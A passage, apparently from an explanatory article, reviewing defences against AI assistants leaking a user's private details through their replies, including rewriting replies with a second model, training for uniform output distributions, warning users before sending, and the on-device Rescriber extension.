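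They also suggest that a second model could rewrite the reply before the assistant sends it. This model would have to remove the cues while keeping the dates and other requirements. The experiments with Reddit comments show that subtle clues easily survive, and rewriting might not remove statistical patterns either. Fairoze and colleagues say that output filters are insufficient, but they didn't test whether varying the output or making replies more similar in length would weaken their classifiers.

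The researchers propose training models so that replies have nearly the same distribution whatever the secret is. This is feasible for a short number, since a model can learn to write the protected number as often as any other. For a secret in ordinary language, they don't know how to train a model to treat the alternatives alike, and nobody can list them all.

Sometimes the user has to decide. The assistant could warn the woman that asking for pasteurized cheese may suggest a pregnancy, and let her choose whether to send the request. Mireshghallah and Li caution that people are poor at spotting privacy problems in an AI agent's actions, so a specific warning is probably more useful than a general request for approval.

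Rescriber is a browser extension that uses a small model on the user's device to find personal details in a message before it reaches the provider. If the user removes a detail at that point, it can't enter the context or, later, the training data, but the assistant also can't use it to help the user.
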